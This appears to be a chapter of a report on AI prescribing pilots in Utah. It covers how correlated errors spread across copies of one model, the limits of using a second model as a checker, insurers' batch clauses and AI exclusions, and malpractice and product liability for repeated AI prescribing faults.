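A disagreement does not necessarily harm anyone. Two doctors may choose different drugs that work equally well, and sometimes the AI is right and the clinician is wrong. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of visits, and expert reviewers judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1% of the mismatched cases they examined.

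A physician and the AI can also agree on a harmful renewal. If the woman who takes lisinopril has dangerously high potassium and nobody has tested her blood, a physician who sees only what the AI collected may approve the renewal too, and the monthly report would then count it as a success.

Five hundred visits are too few to rule out rare serious errors, for the same reason that a supervised trial needs thousands of cases. If the AI made a life-threatening mistake in one case in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 500 visits. Even if perfect reviewers had checked 600 completed renewals in the pilot and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200.

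A regulator can find some rare errors faster by having testers invent a thousand patients with conflicting prescriptions or hidden pregnancies than by waiting for real ones. The state received a report from outside testers who tried to make Doctronic's system fail. They found potential weaknesses when users set out to trick it, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

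### An AI that diagnoses acne

In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed an AI to diagnose patients with acne and start treatment. The company, Nolla Health, announced the pilot on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that a patient pays $4.99 a month for an app, scans their face and answers questions about their medical history. The AI then identifies the acne, scores its severity and recommends one or more of eight topical treatments.

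Doctronic's AI decides whether to continue a treatment a doctor has already chosen. Nolla's AI makes the first decision, so there is no earlier prescription to check it against. But its task is far narrower. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A mistake with an acne cream is also usually less dangerous than one with a blood thinner.

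Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says the drugs' adverse effects are limited to skin irritation or dryness. But a wrong diagnosis could also harm a patient, who could spend months treating the wrong condition.

| Pilot | What the AI decides | Reviewed before the pharmacy receives it | Reviewed afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Whether to renew one of about 190 medicines | First 250 in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | 5% to 10% each month | No figure in the signed agreement |
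| Legion Health | Whether to renew a psychiatric medicine | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Whether the patient has acne, and which treatment to start | First 100 | Next 400, weekly | At least 10% each month | At least 95% |

In the first stage of the acne pilot, two independent physicians have to approve each prescription. The AI prescribes without direct human oversight only in later stages, although some headlines described the whole pilot that way. Using two physicians is a better test than using Doctronic's single reviewer, because it also shows how often physicians disagree with each other. But the first stage covers only 100 cases. If the AI misdiagnosed one patient in 100 on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing that stage without a misdiagnosis.

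To move to the second stage, Nolla must meet the required agreement rate, and its AI must have treated nobody whom the rules exclude. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The office had to ask Doctronic to change its terms on this point after launch. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

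## The same error across many cases: detection, losses and insurance

Nolla's duty to bring back full review after one severe injury would be harsh for a doctor, who usually carries on working after one bad outcome. It makes more sense for software, because the fault that injured one patient may soon injure thousands more. Copying creates this risk even if the AI makes no more errors on average than the doctors it replaces.

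### The average and the spread

Suppose the night-time message service answers a million patients, and each answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error, the same as a doctor's would. If N is the number of cases and p is the probability of an error in each, the expected number of errors is Np, or 1,000. How far the real number may stray from 1,000 depends on r, the correlation between errors in any two cases. When r is 0, an error in one case tells us nothing about the next. When r is 1, either every answer is wrong or none is. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is:

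Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent cases. The bracket increases it, because each case has N − 1 others that might go wrong along with it. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical result and the average. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 32, so the service will almost always make between 900 and 1,100 errors. If r is only 0.01, the bracket is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 3,160.

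The standard deviation can be three times the average even though no version of the model can make fewer than zero errors. For example, eleven versions could each answer a million patients, with ten making no serious errors and the other making 11,000. The average is still 1,000 per version, the standard deviation is about three times that, and the correlation is 0.01.

Doctors repeat their own mistakes too. Suppose r is also 0.01 among the 2,800 visits that one doctor handles in a year, and 0 between different doctors. A million visits require about 357 doctors, and the standard deviation of their total number of errors is about 170. Each doctor's errors are as correlated as the AI's, but one doctor's bad habit can affect at most 2,800 visits a year.

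The formula simplifies by using one p for every case and one r for every pair of cases. In practice, a patient with five prescriptions is harder to advise than a patient with a cold, and two methotrexate renewals are far more likely to go wrong together than a methotrexate renewal and a question about a rash. The formula also counts a harmless slip and a fatal dose as one error each. The figure of 0.01 is illustrative, and the true figure for a medical AI would depend on the model, its instructions and the patients who use it.

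### How pooled cases reveal a fault

The same scale can help a licensing board detect a rise in error rates. If one physician's rate of serious errors doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the expected number in 2,000 cases rises from 2 to 4. A board could not fairly act on such counts, because a physician whose rate has not changed has a 14% chance of making four or more errors, and one whose rate has doubled has a 24% chance of making two or fewer.

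If the board instead pools 100,000 cases from copies of one version, the same change raises the expected number of errors from 100 to 200. At the old rate the standard deviation would be about 10, so 200 errors would be ten standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens by chance. A service that answers a million patients a day reaches 100,000 cases in under two and a half hours, while a physician takes 36 years.

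The board has this advantage only if someone records what happened to the patients, links each outcome to the version that advised them, and examines the results. The table shows how quickly a doubled error rate becomes undetectable as the records get worse.

| Records for 100,000 cases | Expected errors on record at the old rate | Expected errors on record after the change | Size of the rise, in standard deviations |
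|---|---|---|---|
| Every error, all from the faulty version | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| A third of the errors | 33 | 67 | About 6 |
| One error in 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Every error, but the faulty version handled a tenth of the cases and nobody recorded which | 100 | 110 | 1 |

Reviewers would still expose the fault even if they missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did. A board that relied on complaints probably would not, because most medical harm never leads to a complaint. The situation in the last row could easily arise at a hospital where the developer introduces a new version gradually under the same product name.

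Even with good records, someone has to group the cases sensibly to detect a repeated error. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 cases are methotrexate renewals, and a new version wrongly writes "daily" in ten of them. The total rises from 100 errors to about 110, which is too small a rise to notice. But at the old rate, the expected number of errors among the methotrexate renewals is 0.1, so ten would stand out.

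Outcomes also arrive late. A patient who takes methotrexate every day may not fall ill for a week or two, and in two weeks the service sends another 14 million answers. A missed cancer may take years to show. Software that checks doses as the system writes them can catch faults immediately, but only those that somebody thought to check for.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms where a single disease can destroy the whole crop. The obvious danger is a sudden shock, such as a change in the economy that makes a credit-scoring formula wrong for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a shock.

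In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they rank the candidates identically, so the second firm to pick gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had its own independent ranking, its first choice would often still be available, and under the model's conditions that person would on average be better than the algorithm's second choice. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

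The hiring result does not show that a shared medical AI makes care worse, because patients do not compete with each other for diagnoses. It may also matter less in practice than it first seemed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk there. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though they accept that some of the objections have force.

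In medicine, the closest parallel to the second firm is a patient who wants a second opinion. The value of asking a second AI depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Asking the same model again

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, points out that a language model set to vary its answers will give a range of them when someone repeats a question. Bradley also found that each model has its own pattern of wrong answers. So a patient who asks another copy of the same model may get a different answer, but it comes from the same set of tendencies.

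Suppose a hospital asks the model every question five times and sends the majority answer. If the model gets a particular question wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but if it gets the question wrong 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong 99% of the time. Voting among copies therefore removes most occasional errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting may not help much either. Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code written by one model varied less than the code it had learned from, whatever the prompt or setting.

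### Asking a different model

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models are more independent. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

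On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

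Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two doctors trained in different countries might also choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and which models and questions they include. A medical board would learn more from a comparison with pairs of doctors answering the same questions.

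The models in Kim's study are also old by now, but newer work has found similar results. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would explain, and a vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have.

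Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors. Even so, an applicant with an unusual CV could not count on getting 20 separate chances from 20 firms, and a patient with unusual symptoms may have the same problem with 20 chatbots.

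For a hospital that wants a second model to check the first, the important number is how often both are wrong about the same case. This correlation is different from r, which concerns one model's errors in two different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured it with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is:

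p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If a prescribing model and its checker each made one error in 1,000 cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in a million. With a ρ of 0.26, both would be wrong in about 260 cases in a million.

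The checker would still flag about 74% of the first model's errors, more than twice the share that Biro's physicians caught. That estimate may be too high, because the models that Gorbett and colleagues tested made errors far more often than one in 1,000, and the rare errors that remain in a very accurate model may be the ones its checker also makes.

Buying the checker from another company does not guarantee that it will catch the first model's errors. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed-family pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues found that the models' own error rates mattered more than their family. A hospital would do better to test possible checkers on its own difficult cases than to choose one based on who made it.

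### Why insurers want independent claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance a year of a malpractice payment, and payments average $433,000, as they did in the United States in 2024. The insurer expects to make 100 payments a year, for a total of $43 million. If the claims are independent, even a very bad year brings only about 130 payments, or $56 million. Each doctor can therefore avoid a small chance of ruin by paying an annual premium that covers $4,330 in expected claims, the insurer's expenses and a margin for bad years.

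Now suppose all 10,000 doctors rely on one AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year of an update that injures one patient of every doctor. The insurer still makes 100 payments a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $4.33 billion. If it had collected $43 million a year, it would almost certainly go bankrupt.

An insurer can predict independent claims, such as those against different doctors, more accurately as it covers more people, but each new customer who uses the same AI adds to the loss that a single error could cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Ordinary software can also cause correlated losses. In 2024, one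 faulty update from the computer security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in unrelated businesses.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, applied the usual tests of insurability to several kinds of AI failure. An ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot passed, because one customer's losses are usually independent of another's, but the failure of a model shared by thousands of customers did not. They found no publicly advertised product that covers such a failure across many policyholders.

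### Eleven claims that counted as one

*Eleventh Circuit Affirms that Eleven Claims Arising Out Of Negligently Repackaging Two Drugs Are “Related Claims”*, on the law firm Wiley's website, describes a case about a professional's insurance after one fault reached many patients. A pharmacy repackaged two drugs in syringes, several of which allegedly became contaminated. Doctors injected the drugs into the eyes of almost three dozen patients. Eleven suffered severe vision loss or blindness and made claims against the pharmacy and the pharmacist in charge.

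The pharmacy and the pharmacist had separate policies, each with a limit of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. Berxi's *What Are Limits of Liability in a Professional Liability Insurance Policy?* describes this as a common arrangement for small businesses. The total limit usually applies over a year. The insurer argued that the eleven claims were related, and a federal appeals court agreed. If each policy therefore treated them as one claim, the patients could receive at most $2 million in total instead of $6 million. This is about $182,000 each, less than half the average malpractice payment.

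Insurers do this with a related-claims or batch clause. A typical early version, quoted in Hangley's *Coverage Perspectives on Batched Claims*, treats "all claims arising out of the same acts, errors or omissions" as one claim. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5619 batch endorsement* (2025), a healthcare wording, applies one limit to a batch no matter how many patients are injured.

Suppose a faulty update causes an AI agent to write "daily" on methotrexate prescriptions, injuring 50 patients. Each has a claim worth $433,000, for a total of more than $21 million. If the hospital's policy has the same limits as the pharmacy's and the claims count separately, the insurer pays $3 million, enough to cover six patients in full and most of a seventh. If they count as one claim, it pays $1 million, enough for two patients in full and part of a third. The hospital must pay the rest, and if it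 cannot, some patients will not be fully compensated.

Under both wordings, the whole batch is also dated from the first claim or report. If one patient complains in December and the other 49 in the new year, the later patients cannot draw on the next year's limits.

A batch clause can also help the policyholder. Venable's *Making the Most of Your Product Liability Insurance* (2026) gives the example of a company that settles three lawsuits over one product for $400,000 each and has a $500,000 deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first). If the three injuries count separately, the insurer pays nothing and the company loses $1.2 million. If they count as one, the company pays a single deductible and the insurer pays the remaining $700,000. If an AI service causes thousands of small losses, the policyholder might be unable to collect anything without a batch clause.

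Lawyers will have to argue about which AI errors are related. Fifty wrong methotrexate prescriptions caused by one bad update are clearly related. But if the same version also misses a blood clot, the patient's lawyer could call this a separate error, while the insurer could trace both kinds of error to one decision to release that version. If a court accepted the insurer's view, all of that version's errors might fall under a single policy limit.

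### What insurers excluded and offered in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this "silent" cover. It may account for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC has an interest in this finding because it sells explicit cover for AI agents, but insurers' recent behaviour suggests that they are worried too.

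The dates below come from Leung and colleagues and from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Armilla | Began to sell liability cover for AI errors, with limits that reached $25 million in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | AIUC | Came to market with cover for AI agents of up to $50 million |
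| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Filed an exclusion for any claim that involves actual or alleged use of AI |
| January 2026 | Verisk | Standard wording took effect that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies |
| January 2026 | Testudo | Began to insure companies that use generative AI against lawsuits |
| June 2026 | CFC | Added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy |
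| July 2026 | Verisk | Confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents |

Some of the exclusions matter more to patients than others. Verisk's wordings exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability policies, which cover things like a visitor's fall in the lobby, but a doctor's malpractice policy is a separate contract. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. Some other insurers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. Berkley's exclusion is more worrying because it is meant partly for errors-and-omissions policies, which cover many professionals and technology companies.

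It is also hard to tell how many customers have lost cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use its own. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard wordings did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that in November the exclusions were still spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most business customers had not checked their policies.

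The new insurance products offer little coverage relative to the number of patients one model can reach. A $50 million policy would pay about 115 claims of $433,000. If one answer in 10,000 injured a patient, a service giving a million answers a day would injure 100 people daily, and their claims could exhaust the policy on the second day. Utah's insurance requirement for AI prescribing companies therefore gives little assurance that patients will be paid unless it also sets a coverage limit suited to the number of patients.

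### Sharing a loss that no insurer can carry

Some insurers limit their exposure through the contract. Munich Re's aiSure backs a company's promise to its customers that an AI system will perform to an agreed standard. Leung and colleagues note that the premium rises with use, that each guarantee has its own limit, and that regular reports can reveal a cluster of failures early. With these reports, the insurer has the same pooled evidence as a licensing board and a financial reason to examine it. It can also see patterns across hospitals that would never share records with one another.

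None of this raises enough money to pay for a very large failure. Hospitals could use models from several developers, which would help if one developer released a bad update, but would help less with errors the models share. They could also form a mutual fund and buy insurance for losses above a certain size. Leung and colleagues think such funds could work in sectors whose members face similar AI risks, but these funds could also put many users of the same model in one pool.

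Investors already carry some disaster risk through catastrophe bonds. They earn interest in ordinary years and lose their money if, for example, a hurricane reaches a set strength. There is no agreed equivalent measure for a faulty model. Withdrawal of the model would be an unreliable one, because a developer might withdraw a version that injured nobody, or leave a harmful one running for months because nobody had noticed the harm.

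CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest correlated losses, as it did for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government would pay only above a high threshold. But developers and insurers may take less care if taxpayers bear the worst losses, so the private share would have to be large enough to keep them careful. CSIS also admits that a nuclear accident is easier to certify because it happens at one known site, while a model's errors may be scattered among thousands of businesses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the abstract of the AIUC report, is more hopeful about private insurance and predicts that cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry collects incident data and agrees on standards.

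A private fund and a government backstop would both have to establish which claims came from the same fault. If a hospital has not recorded which version of the agent wrote each prescription, an insurer cannot tell whether 50 errors came from one bad update or were unrelated.

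## Malpractice claims against an AI that acts in many places at once

An injured patient who sues also has to show where the error came from, and few courts have ruled on such claims. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and called the case law sparse. They included cases about software that managed care or resources, doctors' use of software in decisions, and faults in medical devices. Lawyers therefore have to rely mostly on the ordinary rules of negligence to predict how a claim over a medical AI would go. Under those rules, a patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

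Suppose the hospital group's service renews 1,000 methotrexate prescriptions a day, and a new version writes "daily" instead of "weekly" on 1% of them. The group takes 40 days to stop the error, so 400 patients get the wrong prescription. Pharmacists and patients catch most of the errors, but the overdoses injure 50 patients. In another town, a tired doctor writes "daily" once, as human prescribers sometimes do, and injures one patient.

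### What a patient has to prove

The doctor owes her patient a duty of care because she is treating him. The AI cannot owe one because the law does not recognise it as a person. The hospital group owes a duty to all 400 patients because it offered them treatment, and a doctor who approves a draft owes one to the patient who receives it. The developer does not treat patients, so a court would probably base its duty on manufacturers' general duty to take care not to injure people who use their products. The developer could argue that a doctor had the final say, which protected the developer in the Alabama heart-screening case. That argument is much weaker if the hospital sends out renewals that no doctor has read.

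To prove the doctor's breach, the patient produces the prescription and calls an expert to testify that a competent doctor would have written "weekly". The doctor's other prescriptions are mostly irrelevant, because courts distrust the argument that someone who was careless before was probably careless again. But the AI's other 399 wrong prescriptions are some of the best evidence against it, since the same version wrote them all. Courts in product cases already admit evidence of other accidents if the circumstances were similar enough. The patient must still connect the fault to something people did, such as releasing the version without testing it on weekly drugs or running it without a dose check. To do that, his lawyer needs the developer's test results, the hospital's instructions and any earlier complaints, as well as the log of the patient's conversation.

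The claimant's experts can also rerun the same version of the AI, which nobody can do with a doctor. If that version has a 1% chance of error on every methotrexate renewal, one rerun will almost certainly produce the correct "weekly". The chance of at least one incorrect "daily" is 63% in 100 reruns and 95% in 300. Ten correct prescriptions in ten reruns would therefore prove very little for the hospital, because that would happen 90% of the time. But the 1% could also come from a few patients whose messages trigger the fault every time, perhaps because they mention another drug that they take daily. If this patient is one of them, nearly every rerun of his conversation would reproduce the error. The two sides should agree on the number of reruns and the settings beforehand, or each could report only the runs that suit it.

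Causation is harder to prove for all 50 patients at once, because each has to show that they took the tablets every day and that the tablets, rather than an infection or another drug, made them ill. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from NSO, which provides malpractice insurance for nurses, lists the developer, clinicians, hospital and patient as possible contributors to an injury. A pharmacist who filled the prescription without questioning it could be another contributor here.

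Case counts sometimes show that a fault harmed patients without showing which ones. Suppose a developer releases a bad update, and missed cancers rise from 100 to 150. The update caused 50 of them, so each of the 150 patients has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it. Civil courts ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so on these numbers alone all 150 patients could lose. Courts have long had this problem with toxic chemicals, because nobody can find out what would have happened to one person without the exposure. With software, experts can run the old version on the same patient's messages. If it catches the cancer in 95 of 100 runs, the update is probably why the new version missed it.

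A court would value each serious injury the same way whether a doctor or an AI caused it. The other 350 patients may have only been frightened and needed a blood test. According to NSO, whether a patient gets any redress depends partly on how attractive the case is to lawyers, and no lawyer will take a claim for a few hundred dollars to trial.

### Which standard of care

The choice of standard hardly matters for daily methotrexate for arthritis, which everyone agrees is wrong. It matters more for an AI that is safer than doctors overall but makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that for every 10,000 prescription renewals, physicians make ten serious errors and the AI makes four. In one bizarre error, a patient who takes levothyroxine for her thyroid mentions that her dog takes it too, and the AI prescribes her the dog's dose. Dogs need much more of the drug per kilogram than people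 do.

| Standard | The dog's dose | A drug interaction that most doctors would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable human professional | Negligent | Probably not negligent |
| A reasonable AI system | Negligent if comparable systems would avoid the error | Negligent if comparable systems would catch it |
| The safest feasible alternative | Liable if a practical safeguard, such as a maximum dose, would have prevented it | Liable if a practical safeguard, such as an interaction checker, would have prevented it |

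Under the human standard, the six errors the AI avoids don't count in its favour. They wouldn't for a doctor either, since a good record is no defence to a careless mistake. But a hospital that switched to the AI could injure fewer patients and lose more lawsuits, because the AI's remaining errors would look absurd to a jury. The human standard is also too lenient where software could do much better than people. A computer can check every pair of drugs against a list in an instant, so it seems odd to excuse the AI for missing an interaction because a busy doctor would have missed it too.

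A comparison with other AI systems would correct that, but it could excuse errors that different models share. If every leading model confused the patient with the dog, a court might find the confusion reasonable. Courts do not have to treat a common failing as reasonable, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

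The safest-alternative standard is the closest to product law, where a patient can often win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Under it, the court examines the choices that affected every case. But a lawyer can misuse the standard by pointing to another version that never confuses dogs with their owners. If that version makes six other serious errors in 10,000 renewals, it is more dangerous. The fair comparison is with the same version plus a maximum dose. Every hospital that used the second-best model or kept its human prescribers would also be at fault if the standard were read literally. Courts usually avoid such results by asking whether the alternative was reasonable, including its cost.

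I would expect the best results from a combination, with the human standard as a minimum and a further duty to adopt cheap safeguards.

David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics, expects AI to gradually change the standard of care for human doctors also, in some subspecialties before others. He says much will depend on how widely other doctors use a tool and whether the FDA regulates it as a device. Small practices could suffer if courts came to expect equipment that only large hospitals can afford.

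### After the first known error

On day 15, a patient's doctor traces a dangerously low blood count to the daily tablets and tells the hospital. By then the version has written 150 wrong prescriptions. The hospital may have a defence to claims over those if it tested the version sensibly and had no warning. Its defence is much weaker for the 250 that follow, because it now knows about the danger and can stop it.

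When an AI has repeated a prescribing error, the hospital has to stop the renewals and find the patients who already have the wrong prescription at home, whereas a doctor who discovers her own slip has one patient to call. With a good log, the hospital could search for "methotrexate" and "daily" and list those patients within minutes. Failing to search could therefore be negligent in itself, even towards patients whose prescriptions the AI wrote before anyone complained.

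One complaint does not prove that the version is faulty. A service that answers a million patients a day will receive many mistaken complaints, and this one could have come from a single corrupted record. But when a complaint concerns a potentially fatal dose, the hospital should at least check the log, rerun the case and look for others like it. The hospital should also tell the developer, since another hospital using the same version may not know about the possible problem. A developer could try to stay ignorant by making complaints hard to file, but that would be risky because negligence law also covers what a company should have known.

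Under the federal rules of evidence and similar state rules, if the hospital fixes the fault, a patient generally cannot use the repair to prove that the hospital was negligent beforehand.

If the hospital knowingly let the errors continue, juries might add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Fifty juries could then each try to punish the hospital for the same 40 days of errors. The Supreme Court limited this in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). A jury may consider injuries to people outside the lawsuit when it decides how bad the conduct was, but it may not punish the defendant directly for those injuries.

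### Malpractice or product liability

A malpractice claim concerns the care one patient received, while a product liability claim concerns the design, manufacture or warnings behind every copy. If the hospital's faulty data transfer corrupted one record, malpractice fits well, because the version worked for everyone else. If the version learned in training to treat methotrexate as a daily drug, a product claim addresses the cause more directly. Patients often do not know which happened when they sue, so their lawyers will usually plead both.

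The choice also affects whom patients can sue. Most courts treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers of the equipment they use, so patients would normally bring a strict product claim, which does not require proof of carelessness, against the developer. Product claims may also fall outside state limits on malpractice damages. But they require costly experts on software design, and Stanford HAI warned that patients may struggle to bring them at all, since software is intangible and its workings are hard to see. State and federal legislators are trying to settle when AI counts as a product.

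A developer might also argue that federal regulation blocks the claim. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the FDA's most demanding form of approval protects a device's maker from many state-law claims. Most medical AI has received an easier form of clearance, which generally does not give this protection.

### One trial or fifty

The 50 injured patients could ask a court to hear their cases together. In a class action, a few of them would sue on behalf of all, but for damages claims the shared questions must outweigh the individual ones. The patients share the question of whether the version was defective, but whether each took the tablets daily and how ill each became are individual questions. Courts often refuse to certify classes in injury cases because of such differences. A court could limit the class to the shared questions. Federal courts can also send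 separate lawsuits to one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and may hold a few test trials to help the parties settle.

Either arrangement would spare each patient the cost of proving the same software fault separately. It might also help the 350 patients with small claims. However, federal courts award damages only for concrete harm, so a patient who threw the prescription away would probably get nothing. An AI company that deals directly with patients may prevent group litigation if its terms of service require individual arbitration and the courts enforce them.

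Patients who sue separately can sometimes rely on an earlier patient's victory. Under issue preclusion, a party that has fought and lost an issue may be unable to argue it again. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already proved at trial that a company sent its shareholders a misleading statement. The Supreme Court allowed shareholders in a separate lawsuit to hold the company to that finding, although they had taken no part in the first trial.

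If the first methotrexate patient proves that the version was defective, the other 49 could try to use that finding against the developer, but each would still have to prove causation and damage. The rule has no comparable effect in the tired doctor's case, because no other patient could use the verdict.

A finding in one case binds the developer in a later case only if the issue is the same, so a finding about the March version has little bearing on a retrained version released in April. The first court must also have actually decided the issue, and its judgment must have depended on that decision. If the jury found for the patient without giving reasons, and either the training or a missing warning could have justified the verdict, later courts cannot tell which fault it found. Judges can avoid this by asking the jury to answer specific questions. A developer can avoid any finding by settling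 the strongest case against it first, because a settlement ordinarily decides nothing that binds it later.

Preclusion works in only one direction here. If the developer wins the first trial, the other 49 patients can still sue, because no court has heard their claims. A developer with an 80% chance of winning each trial has only about an 11% chance of winning ten in a row. If a single loss bound it in every remaining case, it would probably have to pay most of the patients for a fault that most juries did not find. In *Parklane*, the Supreme Court discussed a similar example in which a railway accident injures 50 passengers, and the railway wins the first 25 lawsuits and then loses one.

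The court therefore let trial judges refuse preclusion where it would be unfair. They may refuse if earlier verdicts conflict, if the first claim was too small to be worth defending properly, if the later suit offers the defendant better procedures, or if the new plaintiff could easily have joined the first suit. These limits are sensible because preclusion applies a jury's finding to other cases even if the jury was wrong. State courts set their own rules, and some still let only the original parties rely on a finding.

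Relying on the first verdict can also reduce what the patients collect. To use it, they have to show that their injuries came from the same fault, which is what an insurer needs to show to treat 50 claims as one under a batch clause. This hardly matters if the developer is rich, but patients who depend on a small company's insurance might do better with 50 separate claims.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

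On 29 October 2026, the AMA issued a brief on who should be liable when clinical AI injures a patient. The brief builds on the association's recent guidance on governing clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong* (Muoio, 2026). The AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations based on their authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians cannot be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control.

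Under this approach, the developer in the methotrexate case would be responsible for a fault in training, and the hospital for an instruction that changed weekly drugs to daily dosing. A doctor who approved the prescription would be responsible only if she had a fair chance to catch the error. The approach suits copied software well because it focuses on who could have stopped all 400 approvals rather than on each approval individually.

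Contracts can undo this division. In the brief, the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses that shift liability to users, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Indemnification is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A hospital that indemnifies a developer might have to repay damages a court ordered the developer to pay for its own bad update.

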